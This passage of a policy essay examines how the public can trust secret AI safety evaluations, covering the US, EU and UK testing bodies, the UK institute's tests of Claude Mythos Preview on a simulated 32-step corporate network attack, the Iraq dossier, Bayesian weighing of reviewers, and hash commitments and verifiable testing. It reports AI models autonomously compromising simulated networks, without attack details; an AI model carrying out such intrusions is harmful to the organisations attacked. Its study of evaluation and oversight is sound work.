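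In June the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao (2026), *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports*). An executive order around the same time invited developers to give national security agencies early access, but gave the government no power to approve or block releases (Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026)). On 3 August the White House said it had finished a voluntary framework for testing models, but it disclosed neither the document nor the metrics (Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Americans therefore could see neither new results from the centre nor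 the rules for producing them, although a government could publish general rules of this kind without helping any attacker.

The centre has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, it has no permanent leader and gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre will soften its findings to suit the industry as a result. Others think being closer to the president will bring it prominence and money. Both could happen, because a centre with more influence over the president's decisions may be less willing to contradict him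 in public.

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can act without a developer's consent. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model, including its source code. It can also make a developer reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines, including those for refusing access or giving misleading answers, can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

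The Commission has begun with binding requests for information. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for a false answer. In the invented case, the developer might have run four virology trials and mentioned only one. If the Commission then requested all of them, the developer would be at legal risk if it withheld the rest. But the developer's answers go to the Commission, which must protect confidential information. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models that pose systemic risk but doesn't require it to publish the results of its own tests, so the virologist might never learn what it found.

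| | How it gets access | What it publishes | What it holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements | Reports on selected models, with success rates and limits; reports on trends | Part of its test suite; some internal estimates; the names of some models under test |
| US centre | Voluntary agreements, often for models with reduced safeguards | The number of evaluations as of May 2026; no new reports on models since it stopped publishing | Its results; the White House has also not released the testing framework |
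| EU AI Office | Legal powers, backed by fines | A list of models that pose systemic risk | Confidential material from developers; it has no duty to publish its evaluations |

The body with the strongest powers has little duty to tell the public what it finds, and the body that publishes most needs permission to test. Following the AAIMES Network's advice to make transparency the default would help, but the advice is not binding.

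### The tests of Claude Mythos Preview

By 14 April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, the UK's AI Security Institute had published its own test results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The main test, The Last Ones, was a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete control, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview made ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It completed all 32 steps in three of them and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. However, it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability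 to attack factories.

In May, the AI Security Institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

| What the two reports gave | What they left out | What a reader could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Completions: 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 | Transcripts of the attempts | The model can carry out an attack like this on its own, but not reliably |
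| The number of steps and the estimated human time | The commands that worked | The task is long, though the 20 hours is only an estimate |
| The token budget, and the fact that results were still improving at its limit | The full instructions given to the model | A better-funded attacker would probably do better |
| Missing features: no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms | Results against a defended network, which the institute had yet to test | Nobody could say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company |
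| The fact that the May version was newer | What Anthropic had changed | Test results for one version may understate what the next can do |

The improvement is uncertain because there were so few attempts. The approximate 95% interval for the true success rate is 11% to 60% for the first version and 31% to 83% for the second. The interval for the difference is about −12 to 60 percentage points, so these results alone don't show that the second version was better. A real improvement is more likely because the second version completed Cooling Tower, which the first had never done.

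Even three completions are strong evidence of danger, because an attacker may need only one. If the true success rate were as low as 11%, ten independent attempts would have about a 69% chance of producing at least one success. In a real attack, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and prevent the next. The institute noted that its simulation left this out, and concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

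The results support part of Anthropic's case for restricting the model. They don't confirm its claim to have found "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities, which would require checking them. They also don't show that Anthropic's limited release was safe, since the institute did not test the controls on the customers who had access. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, so anyone can ask whether the companies restricted similarly capable models to a similar degree.

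Outsiders could draw their own conclusions from the published figures. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) describes an argument by the writer Drew Breunig. Breunig reasoned that because the model got further the more tokens it used, defenders may have to spend more on finding flaws in their systems than attackers spend on exploiting them. He may be wrong, because finding flaws is only part of defending a network, but he could make the argument, and others can dispute it, without seeing a working attack.

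The institute left out the most hazardous material, but it could safely have said more about its relationship with Anthropic. Neither report states the terms on which Anthropic gave the institute access, or whether Anthropic saw the text before publication. Readers need both facts to judge how independent the results are, and neither would help an attacker.

### The dossier on Iraq's weapons

One of the best-documented failures of a government summary of secret evidence is the dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction that Britain published on 24 September 2002. It was based on the work of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), a body of senior officials that assesses secret intelligence for ministers. In the foreword, the prime minister, Tony Blair, wrote that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Britain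 joined the invasion of Iraq six months later, and inspectors afterwards found no stockpiles of these weapons.

In 2004 a committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, compared the dossier with the secret assessments behind it. The assessments contained warnings that the dossier did not make clear. In March 2002 the JIC had called its intelligence on the weapons "sporadic and patchy", and it told ministers two weeks before the dossier appeared that intelligence "remains limited". The Butler Review called the failure to convey such warnings a serious weakness. It found that the dossier's judgements went to the outer limits of the available intelligence, though not beyond them, and that readers may have thought the evidence was fuller and firmer than it was. Blair may have strengthened that impression when he told Parliament that the intelligence picture was "extensive, detailed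 and authoritative".

The best-known example is the claim that Iraq could have some of these weapons ready within 45 minutes of an order to use them. The dossier did not specify what kind of weapon. Officials believed the claim referred to battlefield munitions, but some newspapers took it to mean missiles that could reach British bases in Cyprus. The review concluded that the JIC should not have included the claim without explaining what it was thought to mean.

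Secrecy within the government also kept out criticism. Defence intelligence analysts doubted the dossier's firm wording on chemical weapons production. Their superiors relied on a new intelligence report that was too sensitive for the analysts to see. According to the review, experts who could judge the report should have seen it. The intelligence service withdrew the report in July 2003, after the invasion.

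The review found no deliberate distortion in the JIC's assessments. A government can therefore publish a misleading summary in good faith, so this case is more useful to readers of test results than a case of fraud would be. Most of what went wrong has a counterpart in reports on AI models.

| What went wrong in 2002 | What to look for in a summary of secret test results |
|---|---|
| Warnings about thin intelligence did not come through | No sample size, interval or account of the test's limits |
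| The 45-minute claim appeared without its context | A striking figure with no task, comparison group or conditions |
| The foreword was more certain than the assessments | A minister or chief executive who claims more than the technical report does |
| The government argued for its policy in the JIC's name | One document that both reports the tests and argues for a decision |
| Doubtful analysts could not see the report that supposedly answered them | An appeal to further evidence that the usual experts have not examined |

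The success rate in the virology trial tripled, but the groups were small and the novices only wrote plans. A minister who announced that "government testing has established that this model triples a beginner's chance of creating a dangerous virus" would be using a true number but omitting the warnings that came with it.

In November 2026 the UK institute's directors warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he included the words "we believe, though remain highly uncertain" when he read their conclusion to MPs. In 10 Downing Street's press release about the hearing, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he says more definitely that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". He was arguing for an international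 agreement that he hopes to conclude in 2027, which gave him some reason to sound certain.

Readers can see the difference because the government published the directors' letter the same day. Burnham had asked the institute to publish it, to his credit, but this means the decision was his. If he had kept the letter private, citizens would have had only his account of it.

### Briefing legislators instead of the public

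A legislator who sees both a secret assessment and its public summary could notice a missing caveat. Governments therefore sometimes offer to brief selected legislators in private when they can't publish the evidence. The argument is that citizens elect representatives to deal with matters they can't follow themselves. Similarly, in law, telling someone's lawyer can count as telling the client.

But that rule is fair mainly because the lawyer can pass the information on and take instructions. After a closed briefing, a legislator usually can't tell voters what she heard or ask what they think of it. She may not even be able to ask an expert. In July 2003, after a briefing on a secret American surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that because he couldn't consult staff or counsel, he felt unable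 to evaluate the programme fully, much less endorse it. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope so that he could later prove he had objected.

A senator briefed on the virology trial would be in the same position. He could learn that 12 novices succeeded, but without help he couldn't tell whether their task resembled a real obstacle. The institute that ran or reviewed the test could explain it to him, but then he would be relying on the people he was supposed to check.

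Legislators can do better when they have time and access to documents. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which meets largely in private, had seen the secret assessments when it reported on the Iraq dossier in September 2003. It found that the dossier had left out the context of the 45-minute claim and that this was unhelpful to readers. But the Ministry of Defence had at first failed to tell the committee that some intelligence staff had put their concerns about the dossier in writing, and the committee called this failure potentially misleading. Legislators who examine safety tests could likewise miss an important objection if nobody tells them about it.

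Briefing representatives therefore fulfills only part of what a government owes its citizens. It can make officials answer to someone with the power to question them, cut their budget or change the law, which is a stronger check than most private reviewers can provide. But it doesn't give the virologist a reason she can assess. Unless legislators may speak about what they learned, it also gives voters little basis for judging them, since voters can't tell whether a silent legislator found the evidence sound or didn't understand it.

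A briefing also does little for people who can't vote in the country where it happens. An epidemic or an attack by a model like Mythos 5.1 would cross borders, but a British citizen gains little when American senators are briefed, because they don't represent her and she can't vote them out.

Much of what legislators need to know could also be made public. On 30 November Burnham published a letter to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who had questioned him about AI, so voters could read it too (Burnham 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*). In August, members of the US Congress began asking why the American centre had stopped publishing its reports, and they could ask in public because everyone could see that it had stopped.

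For evidence that really is hazardous, legislators could have a narrower job. They could employ their own technical staff to compare the secret file with the public summary, then say publicly whether the summary is fair. A legislator doesn't have to understand virology to notice that the words "small sample" appear only in the secret version. She might tell the neighbour, "I have compared the two, and the public version leaves out no warning that matters." He would still have to trust her and still not know whether the trial was any good, but he would have some protection against the mistake the government made in 2002.

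## Judging reviewers whose evidence one cannot see

When a legislator compares a secret file with its public summary, citizens still have to decide whether to believe someone about evidence they can't see, much as they do with a private reviewer or a government institute. Philosophers have worked on a milder version of this problem, in which the evidence is public but most people can't follow it.

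### How laypeople judge experts

The philosopher John Hardwig held that laypeople rely on experts blindly, because they lack the experts' reasons. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that a layperson who lacks those reasons can still have her own grounds for thinking the expert's reasons are good. He lists five sources of such grounds when two experts disagree: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings from people in the field, signs of interest or bias, and the experts' past records.

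In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Anderson (2011) sets out similar tests for citizens with a high-school education and access to the web. They first ask how expert a person is, on a scale from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to leaders of the relevant field. They then look for signs of dishonesty, such as money from someone with a stake in the claim, faked data or selective use of statistics. The third test is epistemic responsibility, which means answering to other people who study the subject. An expert fails it by refusing to share data "for no good reason", going to the press before making her case to other experts, or repeating a refuted claim without responding to the refutation. Finally, citizens ask whether the trustworthy experts agree. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until they do.

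She tried these tests on climate change and found what she needed within the first few results of a web search, including a survey of the scientific literature and a consensus report by leading climate scientists. A similar search would find nothing about the virology trial, because only the developer's staff and three reviewers have read the file.

### What secrecy takes away

| Evidence about the reviewer | What remains when the file is secret |
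|---|---|
| Credentials | Nearly everything: anyone can look up her training, posts and publications |
| Interests | Most of it, if she and the developer disclose fees, shares and other work |
| Past record | Her public work; her earlier secret reviews count only once someone can check them |
| Arguments | Those she can make without revealing the file |
| Criticism by other experts | Little: only people who have seen the file can say she misread it |
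| Agreement among experts | Very little: at most, the agreement of the few people who were let in |

Credentials show that a reviewer was able to judge the trial well, but not that she did. They are also more useful for judging a virologist than a tester of AI models, because AI testing is too new to have many settled qualifications.

Interests are easy to look up and can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove that anyone lied, since companies may sponsor studies of drugs they already expect to do well. But a reader can still discount a favourable report from a paid researcher, because such reports are common whatever the merits of the drug. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole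 field is harder for laypeople to detect. For example, researchers who compete for funding may habitually overstate the strength of their evidence. A citizen who suspects that people who test AI for catastrophic risks do this can't check by reading their declarations of interests.

Secrecy also makes it harder for laypeople to judge experts by whether they answer objections. Goldman says that a layperson who can't follow a debate may still notice that one expert always has an answer and the other doesn't. Anderson gives an example in which someone denies that there are any transitional fossils, hears a list of fossils that lead step by step to the modern whale, and simply repeats the denial. Anyone can see that he hasn't answered. If he had wrongly said that two of the animals were reptiles, a layperson couldn't have faulted him for failing to answer. Secrecy lets a developer give every objection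 a reply that has the form of an answer: "The withheld transcripts deal with that." The virologist can't complain that the developer ignored her, and she can't find out whether the transcripts deal with her objection. The developer could improve on this by asking a reviewer to say, for each objection, whether the transcripts contain an answer.

Secrecy harms peer criticism most. On Anderson's test, a refusal to share data is a bad sign only if there is no good reason for it, so a real hazard excuses the developer. But the criticism other scientists would have offered is still missing. Releasing the data wouldn't guarantee that criticism either. In a pilot study, Navaie looked at ten published papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. One person did the coding, and with so few papers the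 true share citing such checks could be as high as 28%, but researchers in this field evidently don't have a strong habit of checking each other's work.

### How much a reviewer's word should change someone's mind

Suppose the virologist starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the danger claim is true, meaning that the model really does make novices much better at the dangerous task. Then she hears someone assert it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, tells her how far to move:

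new belief = *p* × *a* / [*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*]

Here *p* is her old belief, *a* is the chance she would hear this assertion if the claim were true, and *b* is the chance she would hear it if the claim were false. The figures below are invented to show how the rule works.

She hears first from the developer. Suppose the developer would assert danger 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not, since alarm can bring publicity and nobody outside can check. Then *p* × *a* is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and (1 − *p*) × *b* is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Her belief that the danger is real rises from 30% to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42), or 39%. She has learned little, because the developer would probably have said the same thing even if there were no danger.

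Now suppose that she relies on an independent reviewer instead of the developer, and that the reviewer would confirm the claim 85% of the time if it were true and 15% of the time if it were false. If the reviewer confirms it, the probability that the claim is true is 0.255 / (0.255 + 0.105), or 71%.

| What the virologist hears | Chance of hearing it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Her belief afterwards |
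|---|---|---|---|
| The developer asserts the claim | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| One independent reviewer confirms it | 85% | 15% | 71% |
| Two independent reviewers both confirm it | 0.85² = 72% | 0.15² = 2.25% | 93% |
| At least one of three reviewers confirms it, and the developer need publish only that report | 1 − 0.15³ = 99.7% | 1 − 0.85³ = 38.6% | 53% |

The third row assumes that the reviewers are independent. Goldman shows that once the first reviewer has confirmed the claim, the second one's agreement is evidence only if she is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. If she would go along with her colleague 80% of the time in either case, the virologist's confidence should stay at 71%. Her agreement can therefore add nothing even if she doesn't follow her colleague blindly. It counts if she could have caught the first reviewer's mistake, either by working from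 the file separately or by looking hard for objections to her colleague's reasons. For the virology trial, each reviewer should regrade the novices' plans and write down a verdict before she sees anyone else's.

The last row shows the effect of an exit clause, or any other right to withhold a report. If the claim is false, each reviewer has an 85% chance of saying so, but the chance that all three will is only 0.85³, or 61%. In the other 39% of cases, the developer has at least one favourable report to publish. When it publishes one, the virologist should be 53% confident in the claim if she knows that the developer hired three reviewers. If she thinks it hired only one, she will be 71% confident, so not disclosing the other two raises her confidence 18 points above what the evidence supports. If all three had to publish and all three confirmed the claim, she could be about 99% sure.

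A split panel is also informative. If two of three equally good, independent reviewers confirm the claim and the third rejects it, the rejection cancels out one confirmation, and the virologist's confidence in the claim is back at 71%.

### When a sceptic doubts the error rates

Nobody has measured how often reviewers of secret AI evaluations are wrong, so a sceptic can reject the 15% figure. If she thinks the reviewer would confirm a false claim 40% of the time, the reviewer's confirmation raises her confidence in the claim to only 48%. Her confidence would exceed 50% only if that rate were below about 36%.

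A more damaging doubt is that the reviewers all share a bias. Suppose the sceptic thinks it equally likely that people in this field are as good as they claim and that they say "dangerous" 85% of the time whatever the evidence. A single confirmation then raises her confidence from 30% to 42%, and a second from the same field raises it to 45%. Further reviewers from that field could never take her past 46%, because each one who agrees makes it seem more likely that they would all have agreed regardless.

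The same suspicion weakens a reassuring report much less. If a reviewer with the original error rates says the danger claim is false, belief in the danger falls from 30% to 7%. For the sceptic who suspects that the whole field is alarmist, it falls to 11%.

Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what we should think when all the available experts may be biased, or when we can't tell which ones are, and suggests that this is our usual situation. The arithmetic suggests that finding reviewers with different biases is a partial answer. Suppose a reviewer is so reluctant to accept danger claims that she confirms only 60% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. She misses many more real dangers than the first reviewer did, but when she confirms a claim, the virologist's confidence in it should rise from 30% to 84%. A reviewer who is a poor choice for finding dangers can therefore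 still be a very good choice for convincing people who doubt them.

A sceptic may doubt that expertise helps at all. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are subject to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. This would seriously undermine a reviewer's forecast of the next pandemic, but it matters less when the reviewer is checking whether 12 of 30 plans met a written scoring key, which is closer to marking an exam. The reviewer's opinion about whether the task resembles a real attacker's obstacle falls somewhere in between, so a cautious reader should give it less weight than the regrading.

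### Is this assessment or deference?

The virologist can make all of these calculations without looking at the developer's reasoning. She judges the reviewer and then takes the reviewer's word about the trial, which looks more like deference than assessment.

Cheng, in *The Consensus Rule*, proposes a rule of deference, under which courts would ask jurors whether the scientific community believes that a drug causes a disease, instead of whether it does. This rule is attractive where a community has studied the drug. In a secret trial, though, the relevant community consists of the people the developer admitted, so asking what they believe means asking the reviewers again. At the other extreme, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that laypeople can reliably reach better justified judgements when experts conflict. If so, the virologist would do better not to try to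 pick the more credible reviewer. But she and her neighbour can't stay out of the matter altogether, because even a person who suspends judgement at 30% has to live with the developer's decision about whether to make the model available.

The deference objection is correct about the trial itself, because the virologist can't look for a gross error in the developer's reasoning. She can only learn that someone else looked and found none. But the objection is wrong about the reviewer, whom she does assess, by standards that other people share and can argue with her about. We can test whether her trust is blind by asking whether her belief would change if she learned that the reviewer held shares in the company, or had approved every model they ever examined. If she were deferring blindly, she would be just as confident whoever had signed the report.

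The philosopher Onora O'Neill has given the fullest account of trust that lies between proof and blind faith. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture on audit, she argues that the aim is to trust people who deserve it and refuse trust to those who don't, rather than to have more trust. Being trusted is poor evidence of deserving trust. She mocks the argument that 50,000 people who buy a biscuit can't be wrong, and a developer that points to its millions of users makes the same argument. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) adds that people's actions are poor evidence of trust when they have no alternative. The neighbour can't opt out of an epidemic, so going about his business doesn't show that he believes the block works.

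O'Neill thinks that to place trust well, people need usable evidence of someone's honesty, competence and reliability in the matter at hand. An audit is indirect evidence of this kind, but an audit system may improve the audited party's behaviour without helping outsiders decide whom to trust. She observes that over two or three decades institutions became formally more accountable while people reported trusting them less, though she is careful about the polls because many people who say they don't trust hospital consultants still want the operation. She attributes the reported decline partly to accounts that were too long and technical for the public to use. A 90-page report on a secret evaluation could easily have the same defect. It would help the neighbour more if the first page stated who chose the reviewer, who paid her, what she wasn't allowed to see, and how often her earlier verdicts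 had turned out to be right.

O'Neill doesn't claim that this removes the risk of misplaced trust. She sees no complete answer to the question of who guards the guardians, and says people need trust because guarantees are incomplete.

### Building a record

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a layperson's best evidence of whether to trust her. His example is an astronomer who predicts an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Only a specialist can assess the prediction today, but anyone there on the day can see whether it was right. If someone repeatedly makes claims that only experts can judge at the time, and laypeople can later see that they were true, laypeople can infer that she knows something about the subject without learning it themselves.

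A reviewer or developer who works in secret can build a record in this way only if the claims eventually come into the open, and only if people can be sure that nobody altered them in the meantime. A hash commitment takes care of the alteration. For the virology trial, the steps would be:

1. The developer completes the file and stops editing it.
2. It adds a long random string, *r*, to the file, *m*, and puts both through a public hash function, *H*, which turns a document of any length into a short code, *c* = *H*(*r*, *m*).
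3. It publishes *c* somewhere that it can't backdate, such as a newspaper or a register that someone else keeps.
4. Later, it gives *r* and *m* to a reviewer or to the public. Anyone can run the same function and see whether the result is *c*.

If the developer changes a single digit in the file, the code changes completely, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file that gives the same code or work backwards from the code to the file. The random string prevents guessing. With 30 novices in each group, there are only 31 × 31 = 961 possible pairs of success counts, so if the developer hashed the counts alone, a reader could quickly hash all 961 pairs and see which one matched.

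The developer can also commit to each part of the file separately. It could then reveal the success counts and the grading rules today and keep the task and the transcripts sealed. A reviewer could pick some of the 60 plans at random, ask to see them, and check that they match the published codes.

A match proves that the file existed when the hash was published and hasn't changed since. The file could still describe a badly run trial, or one that never took place, because a developer could invent the data and then publish its hash. The commitment also doesn't oblige anyone to disclose the file.

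### The vulnerabilities that Anthropic committed to

Anthropic has used this method on a large scale. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published hashes of the details of many unpatched vulnerabilities and promised to reveal the specifics once a fix was in place. By 2 November, the public ledger on its disclosure dashboard had 7,349 entries, each a hash of one finding (Anthropic, 2026). An entry shows only the hash and a date until Anthropic tells the program's maintainers about the flaw. The ledger then adds the flaw's severity, and it adds the program's name and the type of flaw when the private disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays on the page, marked as withdrawn, which makes it harder to drop mistakes quietly.

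The dates are the weak point because they come from Anthropic's own records, and the company says a date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. A sceptic should therefore count a commitment only from the day somebody outside the company first saw or saved it.

The ledger is more useful when readers also know what happened to the flaws. In April the flyingpenguin blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that the model's system card didn't list the vulnerabilities, break them down by severity or give a false-positive rate, although newspapers were repeating the claim that there were thousands. Seven months later, outsiders have some of this information. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws. Six outside security firms had examined 6,376 of them and judged 6,009, or 94%, to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, who had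 fixed 629.

Anthropic engaged the six firms, and their 94% includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. It also covers only the candidates they examined. Anthropic gives priority to the more serious ones, so the other 31,590 may contain more false alarms. Anthropic reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, 3,225 of them without the firms' check. The number of fixes is a slower but tougher measure, as Anthropic says. Maintainers of free software don't work for the company and have little reason to change code that has no flaw.

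This resembles Goldman's eclipse example. In April only people with access to the details could tell whether a given flaw existed. Once a fix is out and the details are public, any competent programmer can check whether the flaw was real, and a layperson can at least see that the maintainers took the report seriously. The claim of "thousands" is now much better supported. However, the figures combine several Claude models and flaws of every severity, while the original claim was about serious flaws found by one model.

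The record supports trusting what Anthropic says about software flaws. O'Neill points out that a parent may trust a teacher to teach arithmetic but not citizenship. Similarly, a reader who has come to trust Anthropic's bug reports has little reason to extend that trust to its judgements about biological weapons, where nothing comparable is public.

### Building one where nothing gets patched

No patch will make the virology task safe to publish next spring. The developer could instead put an encrypted copy of the file in a sealed archive with an opening date, say in 20 years. An outside body would hold the copy, and five people would each hold part of the key. Any three of them could open the archive together, but no one person could open it early or block its opening. The published hash would show that the archive contained the original file. If the contents were still dangerous then, the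 keyholders could postpone the opening, but they would have to announce this and give a reason.

A sealed archive can support the virologist's belief today only through its effect on the people involved. A reviewer who knows that other virologists will read the file in 2046 has a reason to be careful, if she expects to care about her reputation then. The archive also stops the developer from destroying the evidence. But nobody can use it to check whether the trial was sound until it is opened, and by then the model will be long obsolete.

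A quicker way to build a record is to test the reviewers. An outside body could give each reviewer a set of old or invented files whose right answers it already knew, some with planted mistakes, and publish her score. Suppose a reviewer confirmed 17 of 20 true claims and wrongly confirmed 3 of 20 false ones. These are the 85% and 15% rates used in the calculation above, and a sceptic would no longer have to take them on faith. But 40 files is a small sample, and the approximate 95% intervals run from 64% to 95% for the true claims and from 5% to 36% for the false ones. If both rates were at the worst end of their intervals, the virologist would be 43% confident in the claim after a confirmation. If both were at the best end, she would be 89% confident. She would need several hundred files, or a number of reviewers with similar scores, to narrow that range much.

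Scores of this kind can also lead to the distortion that O'Neill describes in schools and hospitals, where people learn to meet the indicator while neglecting the job. Reviewers might become very good at finding planted mistakes and stop asking whether the whole trial was worth running. The outside body could reduce this by mixing the test files with real work, so that reviewers didn't know which was which.

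### Proving that a test took place

A commitment can't show that anyone ran the test it describes, but two newer techniques can, at least when a computer carries out the whole test.

The first uses secure hardware. Some chips have a protected area that even the owner of the machine can't read or alter while a program is running. The developer loads the model, the questions and the scoring program into it. The chip computes a hash of each, runs the test, and signs the score and the hashes with a key that the manufacturer built in. Anyone with the manufacturer's public key can check the signature and confirm that a model with this hash got this score on questions with that hash, without learning anything about the questions themselves.

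The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a reader check that a calculation came out as stated without seeing what went into it. The developer commits to the model and the questions, runs the test, and publishes a proof that the committed model gets the stated score on the committed questions. Readers don't have to rely on a chip maker, but producing the proof takes vastly more computing than running the test, which makes the method hard to use on the largest models.

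| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | The file existed by a certain date and nobody has changed it since | Whether the file is true, whether the test was any good, whether there were other files |
| Sealed archive | The evidence survives, if the keepers do their job | Everything about its quality until the opening date |
| Publication after a patch | The flaw was real and the developer knew of it earlier | Whether the findings still in secret are as good |
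| Secure hardware | This model got this score on these questions | Whether the questions measure danger; whether the chip is secure |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The same, without relying on a chip | Whether the questions measure danger |

O'Neill remarks that people who have proofs don't need trust, and that would be true of the score itself. But people would still need to trust other parts of the evaluation. A developer could write a hundred weak questions, run them on secure hardware and publish a valid proof that its model had failed them all, so somebody competent still has to read the questions. The developer could also test one version of the model and release another, unless it proved separately that the model answering the public had the same hash.

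These methods would help the neighbour more than the virologist. The neighbour wants to know whether the block works, and an automated test can answer part of that question by putting several thousand forbidden requests to the model with its safeguards on and counting how many get through. A chip could verify that count, and a reviewer could vouch for the requests. The virologist cares about a trial with 60 people and two human graders. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the grades were added up correctly, but no chip monitored the novices as they wrote their plans, and only a person who checks the recruitment records can say whether they were novices.
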